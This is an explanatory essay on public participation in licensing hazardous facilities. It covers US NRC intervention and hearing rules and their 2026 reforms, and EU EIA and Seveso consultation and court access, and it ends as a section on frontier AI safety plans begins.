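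Many objections fall outside the scope of a hearing because the NRC settles many questions by general rule and does not let petitioners reopen them in an individual case without a waiver. In reactor licence renewals, for example, the agency covers many environmental effects in one study for all plants. A federal appeals court approved this approach to severe accidents in July 2026 (Patel, 2026, *Federal Court Upholds NRC’s Generic Severe-Accident Review for Nuclear Plant License Renewals*). A neighbour who thinks the general study understates the danger at her local plant therefore has to persuade the agency that the plant is exceptional.

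### Disclosure, hearing and appeal

If the board admits the flood contention, the resident becomes an intervenor and the parties exchange documents. Before 2004, she could usually have questioned the company's witnesses under oath before the hearing and cross-examined them during it. The NRC's *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004) replaced these procedures in most cases. The agency expected many applications for new facilities, licence renewals and waste storage, and it wanted procedures that suited the type of case and made better use of everyone's limited resources.

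Under the 2004 rules, each party must hand over the documents relevant to the admitted contention without waiting for a request, and keep adding to them throughout the case. The parties then submit written testimony and suggest questions for the witnesses. At the hearing, the judges ask the questions. A party may cross-examine a witness only if the board agrees that cross-examination is necessary for an adequate record. The NRC kept the trial-like procedure for a few kinds of case, including uranium enrichment plants and reactor disputes that depend on whether an eyewitness is telling the truth.

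Citizens Awareness Network, a New England anti-nuclear group, and several other organisations sued. They argued that the Atomic Energy Act entitled intervenors to a formal hearing and that the new procedure did not qualify as one. A federal appeals court in Boston ruled against them in December 2004. It concluded that the new rules met the standard for formal hearings, so it did not need to decide whether the Act required them. Federal law guarantees only as much cross-examination as a full and true disclosure of the facts requires, and a board could still allow that much. The court added that an intervenor could return to court if a board refused necessary cross-examination.

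It is hard to judge how much intervenors lost under the 2004 rules. Judges with technical training may ask better questions about a flood model than an inexperienced lawyer would, and intervenors no longer pay for weeks of questioning witnesses. But intervenors can no longer follow up an evasive answer themselves, and without depositions they depend more on the company to recognise which of its documents matter. The NRC's *Amendments to Adjudicatory Process Rules and Related Requirements* (2012) corrected errors and omissions in the 2004 rules but kept their basic design.

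The board then issues a decision, which takes effect immediately unless someone obtains a stay. If the resident loses before both the board and the commissioners, she has 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. If the board had rejected her petition at the start, she could have appealed the rejection to the commissioners immediately.

### What intervenors have won since 1989

In published estimates, the NRC expects about 15 proceedings a year to attract hearing requests, according to Gayed. It expects to grant requests in about nine of them (60%) and expects about five of the 15 to reach an evidentiary hearing. These figures suggest that the 1989 test is less of a barrier than its critics fear, although a case counts as granted even if the board admits one contention and rejects twenty. The figures do not show who wins. The best evidence on outcomes is a small number of well-known cases.

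The clearest victory concerned a uranium enrichment plant in Claiborne Parish, Louisiana. Louisiana Energy Services applied in 1991 to build it between Forest Grove and Center Springs, two small African American communities, and a local group called Citizens Against Nuclear Trash intervened. Its expert, the sociologist Robert Bullard, found that as the company narrowed its list of sites, the average share of Black residents within a mile rose from 28% for the first 78 sites to 37% for the remaining 37 and 65% for the last six, and the share at the site it picked was 97%.

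In May 1997 the licensing board refused the licence, finding that the NRC's staff had not properly examined whether race had influenced the choice. The commissioners partly reversed the decision in April 1998. They ruled that an environmental review was the wrong place to investigate racial motives, but agreed with the board that the staff had to examine the plant's effects on the two communities more closely, including the closure of the road between them. The company withdrew its application the same month. The intervenors had kept the plant out of their neighbourhood, but the company later built an enrichment plant in New Mexico.

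Utah won a similar ruling in 2003 but later lost. A group of utilities called Private Fuel Storage wanted to keep used reactor fuel in steel and concrete casks on the Skull Valley Goshute reservation, under a route that Air Force F-16s flew thousands of times a year. The state argued that a jet might crash into the site. The licensing board calculated the chance at more than four in a million per year, above the NRC's limit of one in a million, and refused to authorise the licence. The utilities then presented evidence that most crashes would not break open a cask, and in 2005 the board ruled for them by two votes to one. The NRC issued the licence in 2006, but the Interior Department refused approvals that the project needed, and nobody built it.

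The prospect of a public hearing may have contributed to the closure of the San Onofre nuclear plant in southern California. A tube in one of the plant's nearly new steam generators leaked in January 2012, and inspections found unexpected wear in many other tubes. Southern California Edison agreed not to restart either reactor without the NRC's permission, then proposed to run one of them at 70% power. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, argued that this amounted to changing the licence, which would entitle the public to request a hearing. A licensing board agreed on 13 May 2013. On 7 June the company announced that it would close both reactors, citing uncertainty about the restart.

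The ruling added to that uncertainty, since a hearing and appeals might have taken more than a year. But the company was already paying for repairs and replacement electricity, and it did not know whether the NRC's staff would approve the restart. The commissioners later vacated the board's ruling because the closure had made the case moot, so intervenors elsewhere could not rely on it as precedent.

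Most successes have been smaller. Concrete at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire was slowly cracking because of a chemical reaction, and the plant's owner asked the NRC to approve a method of monitoring the concrete. C-10, a group from across the border in Massachusetts, won a hearing on whether the owner's laboratory tests represented the plant's concrete. In 2020 the licensing board approved the method but added four conditions, including more frequent checks on parts of the structure. The NRC had granted the owner's request before the hearing, as it may when it finds that a licence change poses no significant hazard.

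New York State and the environmental group Riverkeeper fought the renewal of Indian Point's licences for almost ten years. They lost many of their contentions, but in January 2017 the owner, Entergy, agreed to close the plant, and the state dropped its opposition to a short renewal. As at Shoreham, much of the opponents' power came from a state government, which in this case could also withhold a water permit. Entergy said that low natural gas prices had made the plant less profitable.

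Intervenors can also correct the NRC's reading of its own rules. The agency was relying on a general environmental study to support second renewals of reactor licences, which would let plants run for up to 80 years. Environmental groups argued that the study covered only first renewals. The commissioners rejected this argument in 2020 but accepted it in February 2022, only after their membership had changed. They shortened the licences of two plants that had already received the extra 20 years, pending a new staff review.

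### NRC v. Texas

The Texas waste store case decided who may challenge an NRC licensing decision in court. Texas had sent the NRC comments on its draft environmental study but had not asked to intervene. Fasken Land and Minerals, an oil and gas company with property in the area, had asked to intervene, and the NRC had refused. Fasken challenged that refusal in the federal appeals court in Washington and lost. After the NRC issued the licence in 2021, Texas and Fasken asked a different appeals court, in New Orleans, to set it aside. That court did so in 2023, holding that federal law does not let the NRC license a private store for used fuel away from a reactor.

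The Supreme Court reversed the decision in June 2025 without deciding whether the licence was lawful. The Hobbs Act lets a "party aggrieved" by an NRC order seek review in an appeals court. Justice Kavanaugh interpreted "party" using section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act, which lets a person with an affected interest request a hearing and requires the NRC to then admit that person as a party. The parties to a licensing case are therefore the applicant and anyone the NRC has admitted. Texas had commented in a separate environmental process, which did not make it a party to the licensing case. Fasken had been a party only to the dispute about whether it could intervene, so it could appeal the refusal to admit it but not the licence.

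The New Orleans court had relied on an exception that lets outsiders sue when an agency acts wholly beyond its powers. Kavanaugh kept this exception very narrow, limiting it to cases where the agency has violated a specific prohibition in a statute and the challenger has no other meaningful way to get to court. Texas and Fasken had another way, which was to ask to intervene and, if the NRC refused, to appeal the refusal.

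Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He thought that Texas and Fasken had both taken part in the agency's proceeding and were parties in the ordinary sense. In his view, the Hobbs Act did not make access to the courts depend on an agency's own intervention rules. If it did, the NRC could protect its licences from judicial review by making it harder to intervene. He would also have ruled the licence illegal.

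The majority's answer, that a court can correct a wrongful refusal, is only partial. A court reviewing a refusal asks whether the NRC applied its admission rules properly, and courts have upheld those rules, which are strict. A resident whose hydrologist's report fell slightly short of those rules might lose the appeal even if the licence had a serious legal defect. The NRC forecasts that it will refuse every hearing request in about six of the 15 proceedings that attract one each year. In those six, no opponent could ask a court to review the licence itself under the Hobbs Act.

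The ruling still has some merit, because it pushes challengers to give their evidence to the agency first, while the agency can still change the licence, instead of saving it for a lawsuit. Texas had the money and lawyers to intervene but chose not to.

### The pressure for speed

Congress and the president have both told the NRC to license reactors faster. The ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024, sets deadlines for certain companies' applications to build an approved design at or next to an existing nuclear site. The agency must finish its safety and environmental reviews within 18 months, complete its hearings within two years and make its final decision within 25 months. In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to decide applications for any new reactor within 18 months and applications to keep an existing one running within a year. It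 also ordered the agency to "streamline the public hearings process".

The NRC began with minor changes in November 2025, when it rescinded a few procedural rules, some because they were inconsistent with statute (NRC, 2025). The two reforms that matter most to a resident followed in 2026.

### The mandatory hearing moves to the start

Until 2026, the mandatory hearing came at the end of a licensing case, after the staff had finished their safety and environmental reviews. The commissioners or a licensing board questioned the staff to check that the reviews were sufficient, and the public could watch.

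The NRC dismantled its mandatory hearing process in two steps. In April, *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) revised the procedural rules. According to *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the agency removed the requirement for specific environmental findings because the Atomic Energy Act does not prescribe the hearing's format or purpose. The June policy statement then turned the hearing into a public meeting near the site, held about 30 days after the NRC dockets an application.

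The agency argued in part that Congress had created the mandatory hearing when commercial nuclear power was "a new, unproven industry" (NRC, 2026). A hearing at the end also came too late for residents to influence much, because the design and the staff's conclusions were largely settled. Senator Anderson originally wanted to make the AEC work in public, and a meeting in the affected town arguably serves that aim better than a technical session at the agency's headquarters.

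Three Mile Island Alert, a Pennsylvania watchdog group, objected to the change and complained in *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing* that the NRC had adopted the policy without taking public comment. The hearing now happens before the staff's safety and environmental reviews exist. A staff facilitator can run it without any commissioner present, and it produces no findings and is not binding.

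The objection about timing is strong. At the new hearing, the resident can ask about the company's flood estimate but not about the staff's reasons for accepting it, because the staff have not yet decided whether to accept it. The commissioners also lose a fixed occasion to question their own staff in public. If nobody contests an application, no judge or commissioner has to hold a hearing on whether the review was good enough.

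### The contested-hearing rule

The second reform changes what happens when someone objects. The NRC's final rule on contested hearings, announced on 30 October 2026, sorts cases into three tracks.

| Track | Typical cases | Time to request a hearing | Target for completing the case, from the hearing notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A new reactor that does not use an already approved design | 60 days | 262 days |
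| Focused | Most licence renewals and changes requested by a plant's owner | 45 days | 217 days |
| Expedited | Certain small increases in a reactor's power | 30 days | 147 to 162 days |

The target for a standard case is 262 days, including 60 for the petition, 35 for the board's ruling on it and 135 for a decision on the admitted contentions. The remaining 32 days match the time allowed under the earlier rules for the company and the staff to answer a petition (25 days) and for the petitioner to reply (seven). In a focused case, the board has 110 days to decide the contentions. Under the old schedule, the evidentiary hearing process was supposed to take about nine months from its start to a decision, but it usually took much longer.

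The largest change is that boards must now start the hearing as soon as they admit a contention, instead of waiting for the NRC's staff to finish their review. The exceptions are when the staff cannot yet take a position or a party plans to ask for a ruling without a hearing. The NRC's general counsel, Matt Pociask, said that a hearing could begin "within a matter of weeks". The rule also ends the staff's duty to assemble a file of documents for the hearing, generally exempts internal text and voice messages from disclosure, and makes oral hearings optional. Parties now have 20 days instead of 25 to ask the commissioners to review a decision.

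Uranium enrichment plants lose the trial-like procedure that the 2004 rules had kept for them. A group opposing such a plant, as Citizens Against Nuclear Trash did, would present its case under the informal rules.

#### What survived from the March proposal

The final rule is milder than the one the NRC proposed on 3 March. That proposal, *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), gave the public 30 days to comment and drew 33 submissions. Gayed's account of the final rule shows which of the main proposals the agency kept.

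| Proposal of 3 March 2026 | Result in the final rule |
|---|---|
| Begin hearings soon after admitting a contention | Kept, with exceptions |
| Set strict deadlines for decisions | Kept, with 10 to 20 more days for several of them |
| Move licence transfers to the general informal procedure | Kept |
| Decide standing and contentions in separate rounds | Dropped |
| Make petitioners present more of their evidence at the start | Dropped |

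The fourth and fifth proposals had worried potential intervenors. The law firm Pillsbury described the separate rounds as an attempt to save resources, but they would also have added a stage at which a petitioner could fail. The demand for more evidence would have been the bigger burden, because the resident would have needed nearly her full case on flooding within two months, before seeing any of the company's internal documents.

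The NRC had also proposed to end discretionary intervention, but it did not mention this in the October announcement that Newsroom America carried. Ending it would change little, because it had hardly ever helped the outside experts it was meant for. In 2006 the commissioners observed that nobody had obtained it in the previous dozen years. The agency could find only two cases since 2004 in which a licensing board had granted it. In one, the petitioner had standing anyway, and in the other the commissioners reversed the board.

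The NRC has long let local groups and state and town governments appear through a member or official who is not a lawyer. Another proposal, made in March, would have affected many more people by requiring a lawyer for everyone except individuals speaking for themselves. The NRC said that non-lawyers often misunderstood the procedure, filed documents that the rules did not allow and failed to state their claims clearly, which used up time that the new deadlines would not leave. Gayed reports that the final rule kept the right of non-lawyers to represent themselves. The March proposal had already preserved that right for individuals, so his account does not settle whether a group can still appear without a lawyer. This matters because a group can pool more money and knowledge than one neighbour has, but may still be unable to pay a lawyer for nine months.

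#### The arguments over the deadlines

The NRC argues first that its older hearing schedule did not fit inside the 18 months that the executive order allows, and that boards often exceeded that schedule. The boards had become generous with extensions, granting them for reasons as ordinary as a complicated application or a lawyer's other cases. In its March proposal, the agency wanted to limit extensions to events outside a party's control, such as illness or bad weather. If an extension threatened to delay the case past the staff's completion date, the party would have to show "unavoidable and extreme circumstances". A board had found such circumstances after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when security information was temporarily unavailable.

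Orrick, a law firm that represents the industry, argues that the disputes in contested hearings often have little to do with important safety or environmental issues, and that the process stayed slow and expensive despite the 2004 reform. The NRC estimates that the final rule will save $67.4 million between 2026 and 2030, about half of it for applicants. An applicant's time on a typical contested case would fall from about 3,925 hours to 3,025. The dollar savings are small compared with the billions a reactor costs, and the agency's stronger argument is about time.

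An earlier hearing could also help intervenors by preventing money already spent from influencing the decision, a concern of the unions at Fermi 1. A board that rules on the flood contention nine months after the notice can make the company change its design before pouring any concrete. The final rule does not change who has standing or raise the standard for admitting a contention.

Cotter complained about early petitions, and the new schedule makes the decision early too, so an intervenor may know less when she has to argue. In a standard case, the 262 days will often run out before the staff finish an 18-month review. The board may therefore decide whether the flood estimate is adequate without the staff's final safety evaluation. If that evaluation later reveals a new problem, the resident must file a new contention. The NRC planned for this in March by leaving time for two full rounds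 of hearings within its deadlines. But it also proposed requiring contentions filed after the first round to meet the tougher standard for reopening a closed record, which it intended to admit only "critical issues".

The shorter deadlines are also harder on volunteer groups than on utilities. They will require more effort early in a case, according to *Up & Atom*, the nuclear blog of the law firm Morgan Lewis. A utility can assign more lawyers and engineers, but a volunteer group has to find an expert, such as a hydrologist, who is free that month, and it cannot easily ask for more time if it can't find one.

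An appeal may come too late to stop construction. The deadlines in the executive order apply to the board's decision, and the NRC does not apply them to appeals. The board's decision takes effect immediately by default, so the agency can issue the permit while the resident is still asking the commissioners or a court to overturn the ruling on her contention. No one knows how often this will happen, because the rule covers only cases announced from 3 December 2026 onwards. A standard case announced on that day would be due for completion on 22 August 2027.

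## Consultation on hazardous plants in Europe since 1982

European Union law has never given the neighbours of a chemical plant anything like the NRC's contested hearing. The EU regulates these sites through directives, which each member state must write into national law. The first such directive, in 1982, entitled neighbours only to emergency instructions. Later ones added access to the operator's safety report, a right to comment on certain decisions, and a route to court that is in some respects easier than the American one.

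### From Seveso to Aarhus

In 1976 dioxin, a highly toxic chemical, escaped from a factory at Seveso, near Milan, and spread across the countryside. Nobody died, but the contamination ruined land and led to the slaughter of many animals. *Major-accident hazards (COMAH)* (2012), a chapter in a manual by the Institute for European Environmental Policy, attributes the law that followed to pressure from the European Parliament. Accidents in Britain, the Netherlands and Germany had also exposed weaknesses in national controls.

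The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 82/501/EEC* (1982), usually called the first Seveso Directive, required companies handling large amounts of dangerous substances to tell the authorities what they kept on site, what could go wrong and how they would respond. Member states had to make sure that people an accident might affect knew about the safety measures and "the correct behaviour to adopt", but the directive gave those people no right to read a company's submission or comment on it. Companies with existing plants had until July 1989 to supply the full details to the authorities.

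The directive also required countries to share the public safety information with neighbouring states, and France's objections to this took about 18 months to overcome. According to IEEP, the French government feared a precedent for its nuclear power stations, although the directive did not cover nuclear plants.

Two disasters led the European Community, the EU's predecessor, to amend its rules. In December 1984 a leak from Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed at least 3,000 people, and in November 1986 a spill from a Sandoz plant in Basel, Switzerland, polluted the Rhine. The Community lowered the thresholds for several substances in 1987. In 1988 it extended the rules to more warehouses and clarified what the public had to be told.

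*Council Directive 85/337/EEC* (1985), the original Environmental Impact Assessment (EIA) Directive, required governments to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, as US law already did for reactors. People could comment on a project, but the directive did not guarantee them access to a court.

The Council of the European Union's second Seveso Directive, *Council Directive 96/82/EC* (1996), gave the public access to safety reports. It also let people give an opinion on new high-hazard sites, certain modifications to existing ones and new developments around them. The Council cited the accidents at Bhopal and in Mexico City, where homes had stood close to dangerous sites. An operator could appeal if the authorities closed its plant, but the directive gave neighbours no right to challenge a decision to let a plant open.

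The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the 1996 directive after analysing 130 major accidents. It concluded that existing knowledge and proper management could have prevented 95% of them. That finding supports closer scrutiny, but mainly by inspectors, because a neighbour reading a safety report can't easily tell whether a company maintains its valves.

The right to go to court came from the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that European countries negotiated through a United Nations commission and signed in Aarhus, Denmark, in June 1998. It covers access to environmental information, public participation in decisions and access to justice. The EU and all its member states have joined, and the treaty binds national courts as well as governments, according to *Access to justice in European Union law* (2019), a guide by the environmental law charity ClientEarth. To comply with the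 treaty, the EU passed *Directive 2003/35/EC* (2003), which strengthened the EIA Directive's rules on participation and added court review. In 2012 the third Seveso Directive extended court review to decisions about chemical sites.

### Commenting on a new plant

The current EIA Directive dates from 2011 and was amended in 2014. Nuclear power stations, oil refineries and large integrated chemical works always need an assessment. For many other projects, each country decides case by case or sets a threshold. Projects exempted at this stage also avoid the consultation that goes with an assessment.

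The developer writes the assessment report, using competent experts. The report must describe the project, its likely significant effects, the measures to reduce them and the reasonable alternatives the developer studied, and it must include a non-technical summary. Since the 2014 amendments, the assessment has also had to cover the effects of any major accident to which the project is vulnerable, so neighbours can raise accident risks as well as noise or pollution. The authority needs enough expertise to check the report.

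Article 6 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2011/92/EU* (2011) governs the consultation. Early in the process, the authority must announce the application online and through public notices or similar means. The announcement must explain who will decide, where people can find the documents and how long they have to respond. People whom the project may affect or who have an interest in the decision (the "public concerned") can then read the developer's report and the main advice the authority has received so far. They have at least 30 days to comment on the report, and must be able to do so while "all options are open". Each country chooses the format, such as written submissions or a public inquiry.

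A neighbour who doubts a company's estimate of flood levels can write to the authority without a hydrologist's report, and the authority has to consider her letter. But the directive does not entitle her to question the company's hydrologist or see the company's internal calculations.

When the authority decides, it must take the results of the consultation "duly into account" and publish its reasons, including how it dealt with the comments. A court can then check whether the authority ignored an objection.

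Consultation can also fail because people do not hear about it in time. Greek authorities assessed a proposed tourist resort on the island of Ios but displayed the documents in an office on Syros, an island about 55 nautical miles away. Several property owners and associations learned of the project only later and sued after the usual deadline. In *Case C-280/18* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a consultation must give people a real opportunity to take part. It also held that the deadline for suing could not run from the date the approval was posted online if the people affected had not had an adequate chance to find out about the approval procedure.

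### Who can go to court

Article 11 of the EIA Directive lets members of the public concerned ask a court or another independent body to review the decision. They can argue that the authority broke procedural rules or that the decision was unlawful. Countries choose between two tests of standing. Some require a sufficient interest in the case, while others, notably Germany, require the claimant to show that the decision impairs a legal right.

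Environmental groups have an advantage because the directive treats any group that meets the conditions in its country's law as passing whichever test applies. Unlike an American group, it does not need a member who lives near the site, so it can defend a river or forest where no individual has a legal right at stake.

In October 2009 the Court of Justice limited how strict the national conditions could be. Stockholm had planned a tunnel about a kilometre long for electric cables at Djurgården, a green area of the city, and the work would have drained groundwater. A local association tried to appeal, but Swedish law let environmental groups do so only if they had at least 2,000 members, and only two groups in the country were that large. The Court ruled that Sweden could not apply this threshold, because it shut out the local groups most likely to care about smaller projects. It also held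 that members of the public concerned could challenge a decision regardless of their role in the earlier procedure.

A second case concerned which arguments a group could use. In May 2008 a regional authority in western Germany gave the energy company Trianel preliminary approval for a coal-fired power station in Lünen. Five protected nature areas lay within eight kilometres of the site. The regional branch of BUND, the German arm of Friends of the Earth, argued that the assessment had not shown that the plant would leave them unharmed. The German court was inclined to agree. But German law let claimants rely only on rules that protected individual rights, and the nature conservation rules protected the general public.

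In May 2011 the Court of Justice ruled that environmental groups could rely on EU environmental law even if that law protected only the general interest. Without this ruling, BUND would have had standing but could not have used its main argument. The German court annulled the approval in December 2011.

By then, Trianel had been building the plant for about three years. The company applied again, the authority issued new permits, and the plant began commercial operation at the end of 2013. BUND challenged the new permits and lost in a German court in 2016. The earlier case helped environmental groups throughout the EU, but it did not stop the Lünen plant from opening. As at Fermi 1, the company kept spending money during the litigation.

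Germany also prevented claimants from raising in court any objection they had not made during the consultation. The Commission sued, and in October 2015 the Court of Justice ruled in *Commission v Germany* (C-137/14) that the restriction was unlawful because the EIA Directive does not limit the arguments claimants can use to challenge a decision's legality. The Court allowed countries to exclude arguments made abusively or in bad faith, and it let Germany keep its requirement that individuals, unlike environmental groups, show a breach of their own rights.

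A European group can therefore challenge an EIA decision in court even if it never commented on the project. This is nearly the opposite of the US Supreme Court's approach in *NRC v. Texas*, where commenting was not enough to allow a challenge. The European rule protects people who missed a notice or did not understand its importance. But an authority may then first hear the best objection in court, after it has approved the project, when changing the design costs more.

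Cost is another barrier. Court review under the directive must not be "prohibitively expensive". In a 2013 case about a cement works in Rugby, England, the Court of Justice held that, under this requirement, the costs a losing claimant has to pay must not exceed her means or appear objectively unreasonable. The claimant still has to pay for her own lawyer, unless she finds one who will work for free or her country provides legal aid.

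All these rulings apply to decisions that EU law already opens to public participation. For other decisions, the Council of the European Union has noted that national rules on access to the courts differ. ClientEarth (2021) complains that the EU has never passed a general directive on access to justice in environmental cases and that "great disparities persist" as a result. ClientEarth brings such cases, so it has an interest in wider access, but the Council's description of the law supports its basic point.

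### The safety report under Seveso III

Neighbours who are worried about an explosion, rather than damage to a protected forest, need the law on major accidents. *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), known as Seveso III, covers sites that hold more than a set quantity of dangerous substances. It divides them into two tiers, and only the upper-tier sites, which hold the most, must produce a safety report.

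Under Article 10, the operator must show in this report that it has identified the possible major accidents, taken the necessary measures to prevent them and limited the harm they could do. It must also show that it designed the plant to be adequately safe, maintains it properly and has an emergency plan for the site. An operator planning a new site must submit the report a reasonable time before it starts construction or operation. It must review the report at least every five years and after a major accident.

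The authority examines the report and sends its conclusions to the operator. If the safety measures are seriously deficient, it must prohibit the site from operating. Article 10 does not require the authority to consult residents on the report, either when the operator first submits it or at later reviews.

#### Reading the report

Article 14 requires member states to make the report available to residents on request, along with the list of dangerous substances on the site. People likely to be affected by an accident must also receive safety instructions at least every five years, without having to ask.

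Residents may see an incomplete version of the report. Under Article 22, the operator can ask the authority to withhold parts of it for reasons set out in the EU's law on environmental information, which include public security and commercial confidentiality. The authority can also withhold parts on its own initiative. The operator then prepares an amended version, which might be only a non-technical summary but must at least give general information about the hazards and the possible effects of a major accident on people's health and the environment.

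Some of this secrecy is justified, because a saboteur could use a full report to choose which tank to attack and to work out how far the gas would travel. But the same details would help an independent engineer check whether the operator had underestimated the danger. Seveso III has no equivalent of the confidentiality orders that US licensing boards use, because it does not make neighbours parties to any proceeding. A resident who thinks the authority has withheld too much can seek a review of its refusal, but it is hard to argue for the release of material one has not seen.

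#### Commenting on decisions

Article 15 requires consultation on three kinds of project: new sites, significant modifications that fall under the planning rules, and new developments nearby that could make an accident more likely or more harmful. The third kind includes housing and schools, so someone who lives beside a chlorine store can object to a proposed school next to the store.

The authority must publish its reasons and explain how it took the comments into account. In accordance with national law, it must also make available the main reports and advice it had received when it announced the project. These might not include the safety report, because the operator of a new site can submit it after the planning decision and before construction. Neighbours may then have to comment on a plant's location before the operator has finished the report, which analyses possible accidents. Cotter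 made a similar complaint about the NRC's early deadline for contentions.

Under Article 12, the authority must also consult residents early when it draws up or substantially changes the external emergency plan, which covers evacuation and other measures outside the site.

Article 23 provides two kinds of review. Anyone can contest the authority's refusal to give them a document, and members of the public concerned can use the EIA Directive's court procedure for the three kinds of project in Article 15. Article 23 does not mention emergency plans.

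| Decision or document | Must the authority consult residents? | Court review under Seveso III |
|---|---|---|
| A new site | Yes | Yes |
| A significant modification under the planning rules | Yes | Yes |
| Nearby development that increases the risk | Yes | Yes |
| The external emergency plan | Yes | None specified |
| The safety report | No | Only if the authority refuses to disclose it |

Seveso III gives residents a say in decisions that may draw on the safety report, but not in the report itself. This limits residents most at old plants, because a refinery can operate for decades without triggering a consultation under Article 15 if it never expands and nobody builds nearby. A resident could read each new edition of the refinery's safety report, find a serious mistake and write to the authority. The authority can order an update if new facts justify one, but the directive does not oblige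 it to rule on her objection. National law might give her stronger rights, since member states can go further than a directive requires.

### How well the rules work

The Commission's latest figures are in *On the implementation and efficient functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025), which summarises reports from all 27 member states for 2019 to 2022. In 2022 Seveso III covered 11,059 sites, of which about 43% were in the upper tier. Germany had 34% of the total and France 11%.

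The public had permanent access to basic information, such as a site's activities and the dangerous substances present, for 96% of sites. That leaves roughly 440 sites without permanent access, although some countries supplied the information on request and some of the gaps were reporting errors. Safety instructions also reached the public for 96% of upper-tier sites, up from 91% in the previous period.

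Emergency planning has improved over a longer period. Only 34.4% of upper-tier sites had an external emergency plan in 2002, according to IEEP, and the share rose to 68.1% in 2005 and 91.3% in 2008. By 2022, 96% either had a plan or had permission to do without one. The directive requires authorities to test the plans at least every three years, but they had not tested 21% of the existing plans in the previous three years. They usually blamed the COVID-19 pandemic, but some cited a lack of staff or money.

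During the four years, nine countries prohibited operation at a total of 67 sites because of seriously deficient safety measures. Member states also reported 62 major accidents. These accidents, together with near misses and one other event, killed 39 people on the sites and one outside.

The European Commission treats the low number of accidents as evidence that the directive works. It may well be right, but the figures include no comparison with similar plants outside the directive's scope, and some accident investigations were unfinished. The figures are also weak evidence about the danger to neighbours, because the main threat to them is a rare disaster that might not happen in any given four years.

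The figures are even less informative about consultation. The Commission counts plans, inspections and closures, but not how many consultations authorities held under Article 15, how many people responded or whether any decision changed. Its report has no equivalent of Cohen's tally of what American intervenors won and lost. For an earlier study of the Seveso rules' effectiveness, in 2008, researchers asked affected companies in eight countries for their views. The companies thought the rules had improved safety without much effect on their competitiveness, but they were poorly placed to judge whether neighbours felt heard.

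#### What neighbours actually receive

*Good Practice Report* (Struckl and Wood, 2024) summarises meetings in 2022 among inspection officials from 25 European countries about the information that Seveso sites must give the public. The countries had no typical approach. In eight, only the operator published the information; in others, only the authorities did; and in the rest, operators and authorities divided the work. In at least one country, officials put nothing online for security reasons.

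People "likely to be affected" by an accident should receive safety instructions. In 16 of the 25 countries, deciding who those people were depended on the operator's own analysis of how far the harm could spread. The Calvert Cliffs licensing board objected to a similar reliance on an applicant's own figures. This reliance matters less under Seveso III, because a resident outside the operator's zone can still request the safety report, though she may not know she has a reason to.

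Technical experts usually write the information, and Struckl and Wood doubt that the public will understand it. Officials disagreed about how much to include, since more detail makes a site more transparent but might frighten people. No law requires anyone to check whether the information is effective. Struckl and Wood say one of its purposes is to reassure the community that the operator manages the risks properly. Information written to reassure people is unlikely to help them find weaknesses in the operator's case.

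National laws do not always match the directive. When the Commission published its report in September 2025, it had six proceedings open against member states for failing to write Seveso III into national law correctly. Residents of those countries may have fewer rights in practice than the directive requires, or may have to go to court to enforce them.

#### Winning without stopping the plant

Court cases provide some evidence about outcomes, though well-known cases are not a representative sample. One of the most important concerned nuclear power, which falls under the EIA Directive but not Seveso III. In 2015 Belgium extended the lives of two reactors at Doel, near Antwerp, by ten years without assessing the environmental effects. Two federations of environmental groups challenged the extension.

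In July 2019 the Court of Justice ruled that Belgium should have carried out an assessment first, because the extension also involved major upgrading work. Belgium's Constitutional Court annulled the law in March 2020 but kept it in effect until the end of 2022 at the latest, to protect the electricity supply while the government did the missing assessment. The government consulted the public, parliament passed a new law, and both reactors ran until 2025.

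The groups had won the legal argument, and people near Doel received a consultation that the government had tried to skip. But it took place years after the decision, when the owner had already upgraded the reactors and the country was relying on their electricity. The directive requires consultation while all options are open, which was no longer the case. The result at Lünen was similar, in that the court found a real defect and the authorities corrected it without abandoning the project.

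European consultation may have effects that these two cases don't show, since a developer might move a storage tank or drop a bad site to avoid a lawsuit. The cases do suggest that court review is better at making an authority repeat a faulty procedure than at stopping a plant, particularly one already under construction.

### Pressure for faster permits

As in the United States, politicians now want permits sooner. In June 2025 the Commission proposed that authorities decide on permits for defence projects, such as ammunition factories, within 60 days. If a project needs an environmental assessment, the EIA Directive's 30-day minimum for comments would take up half of that time. Member states can already exempt a project from assessment, case by case, if its sole purpose is defence and they think an assessment would interfere with that purpose.

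The Commission followed in December 2025 with a broader package of environmental measures, including a proposal to speed up environmental assessments in general. Faster assessments could help the environment as well as business, because slow permits delay wind farms and cleaner factories along with dangerous ones, and a company may keep running an old plant while it waits for permission to replace it. Shorter deadlines need not weaken consultation if they cut the months an application spends waiting in an office. They would do more harm if they left authorities too little time to investigate what residents tell them.

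In May 2026, the official consolidated text of the EIA Directive itself was still the May 2014 version. Neighbours therefore kept the 30-day minimum for consultation and the right to go to court under the directive.

The Commission has also simplified the reports that member states submit about Seveso III. The new format, adopted in January 2025, concentrates on numerical and standardised data, and governments will first use it in 2027 to report on the years 2023 to 2026. This should make it easier to compare countries on, for example, untested emergency plans, but someone would still have to read the decisions to find out whether residents' comments affect them.

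## How frontier AI safety plans became law, 2023 to 2026

The public's position on frontier AI safety plans is now broadly similar to that of a refinery's neighbours under Seveso III. Companies published the first plans voluntarily in 2023. California made publication compulsory in 2026, New York will do so in January 2027, and the EU's rules rely more on reports to officials. The public can now read more about safety plans as a result, but none of these laws entitles it to a decision on whether a plan is good enough.

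### Voluntary plans and the Seoul commitments

The AI company Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Anyone could read the plans online and criticise them. The companies had no specific legal duty to publish the plans, follow them or answer critics.

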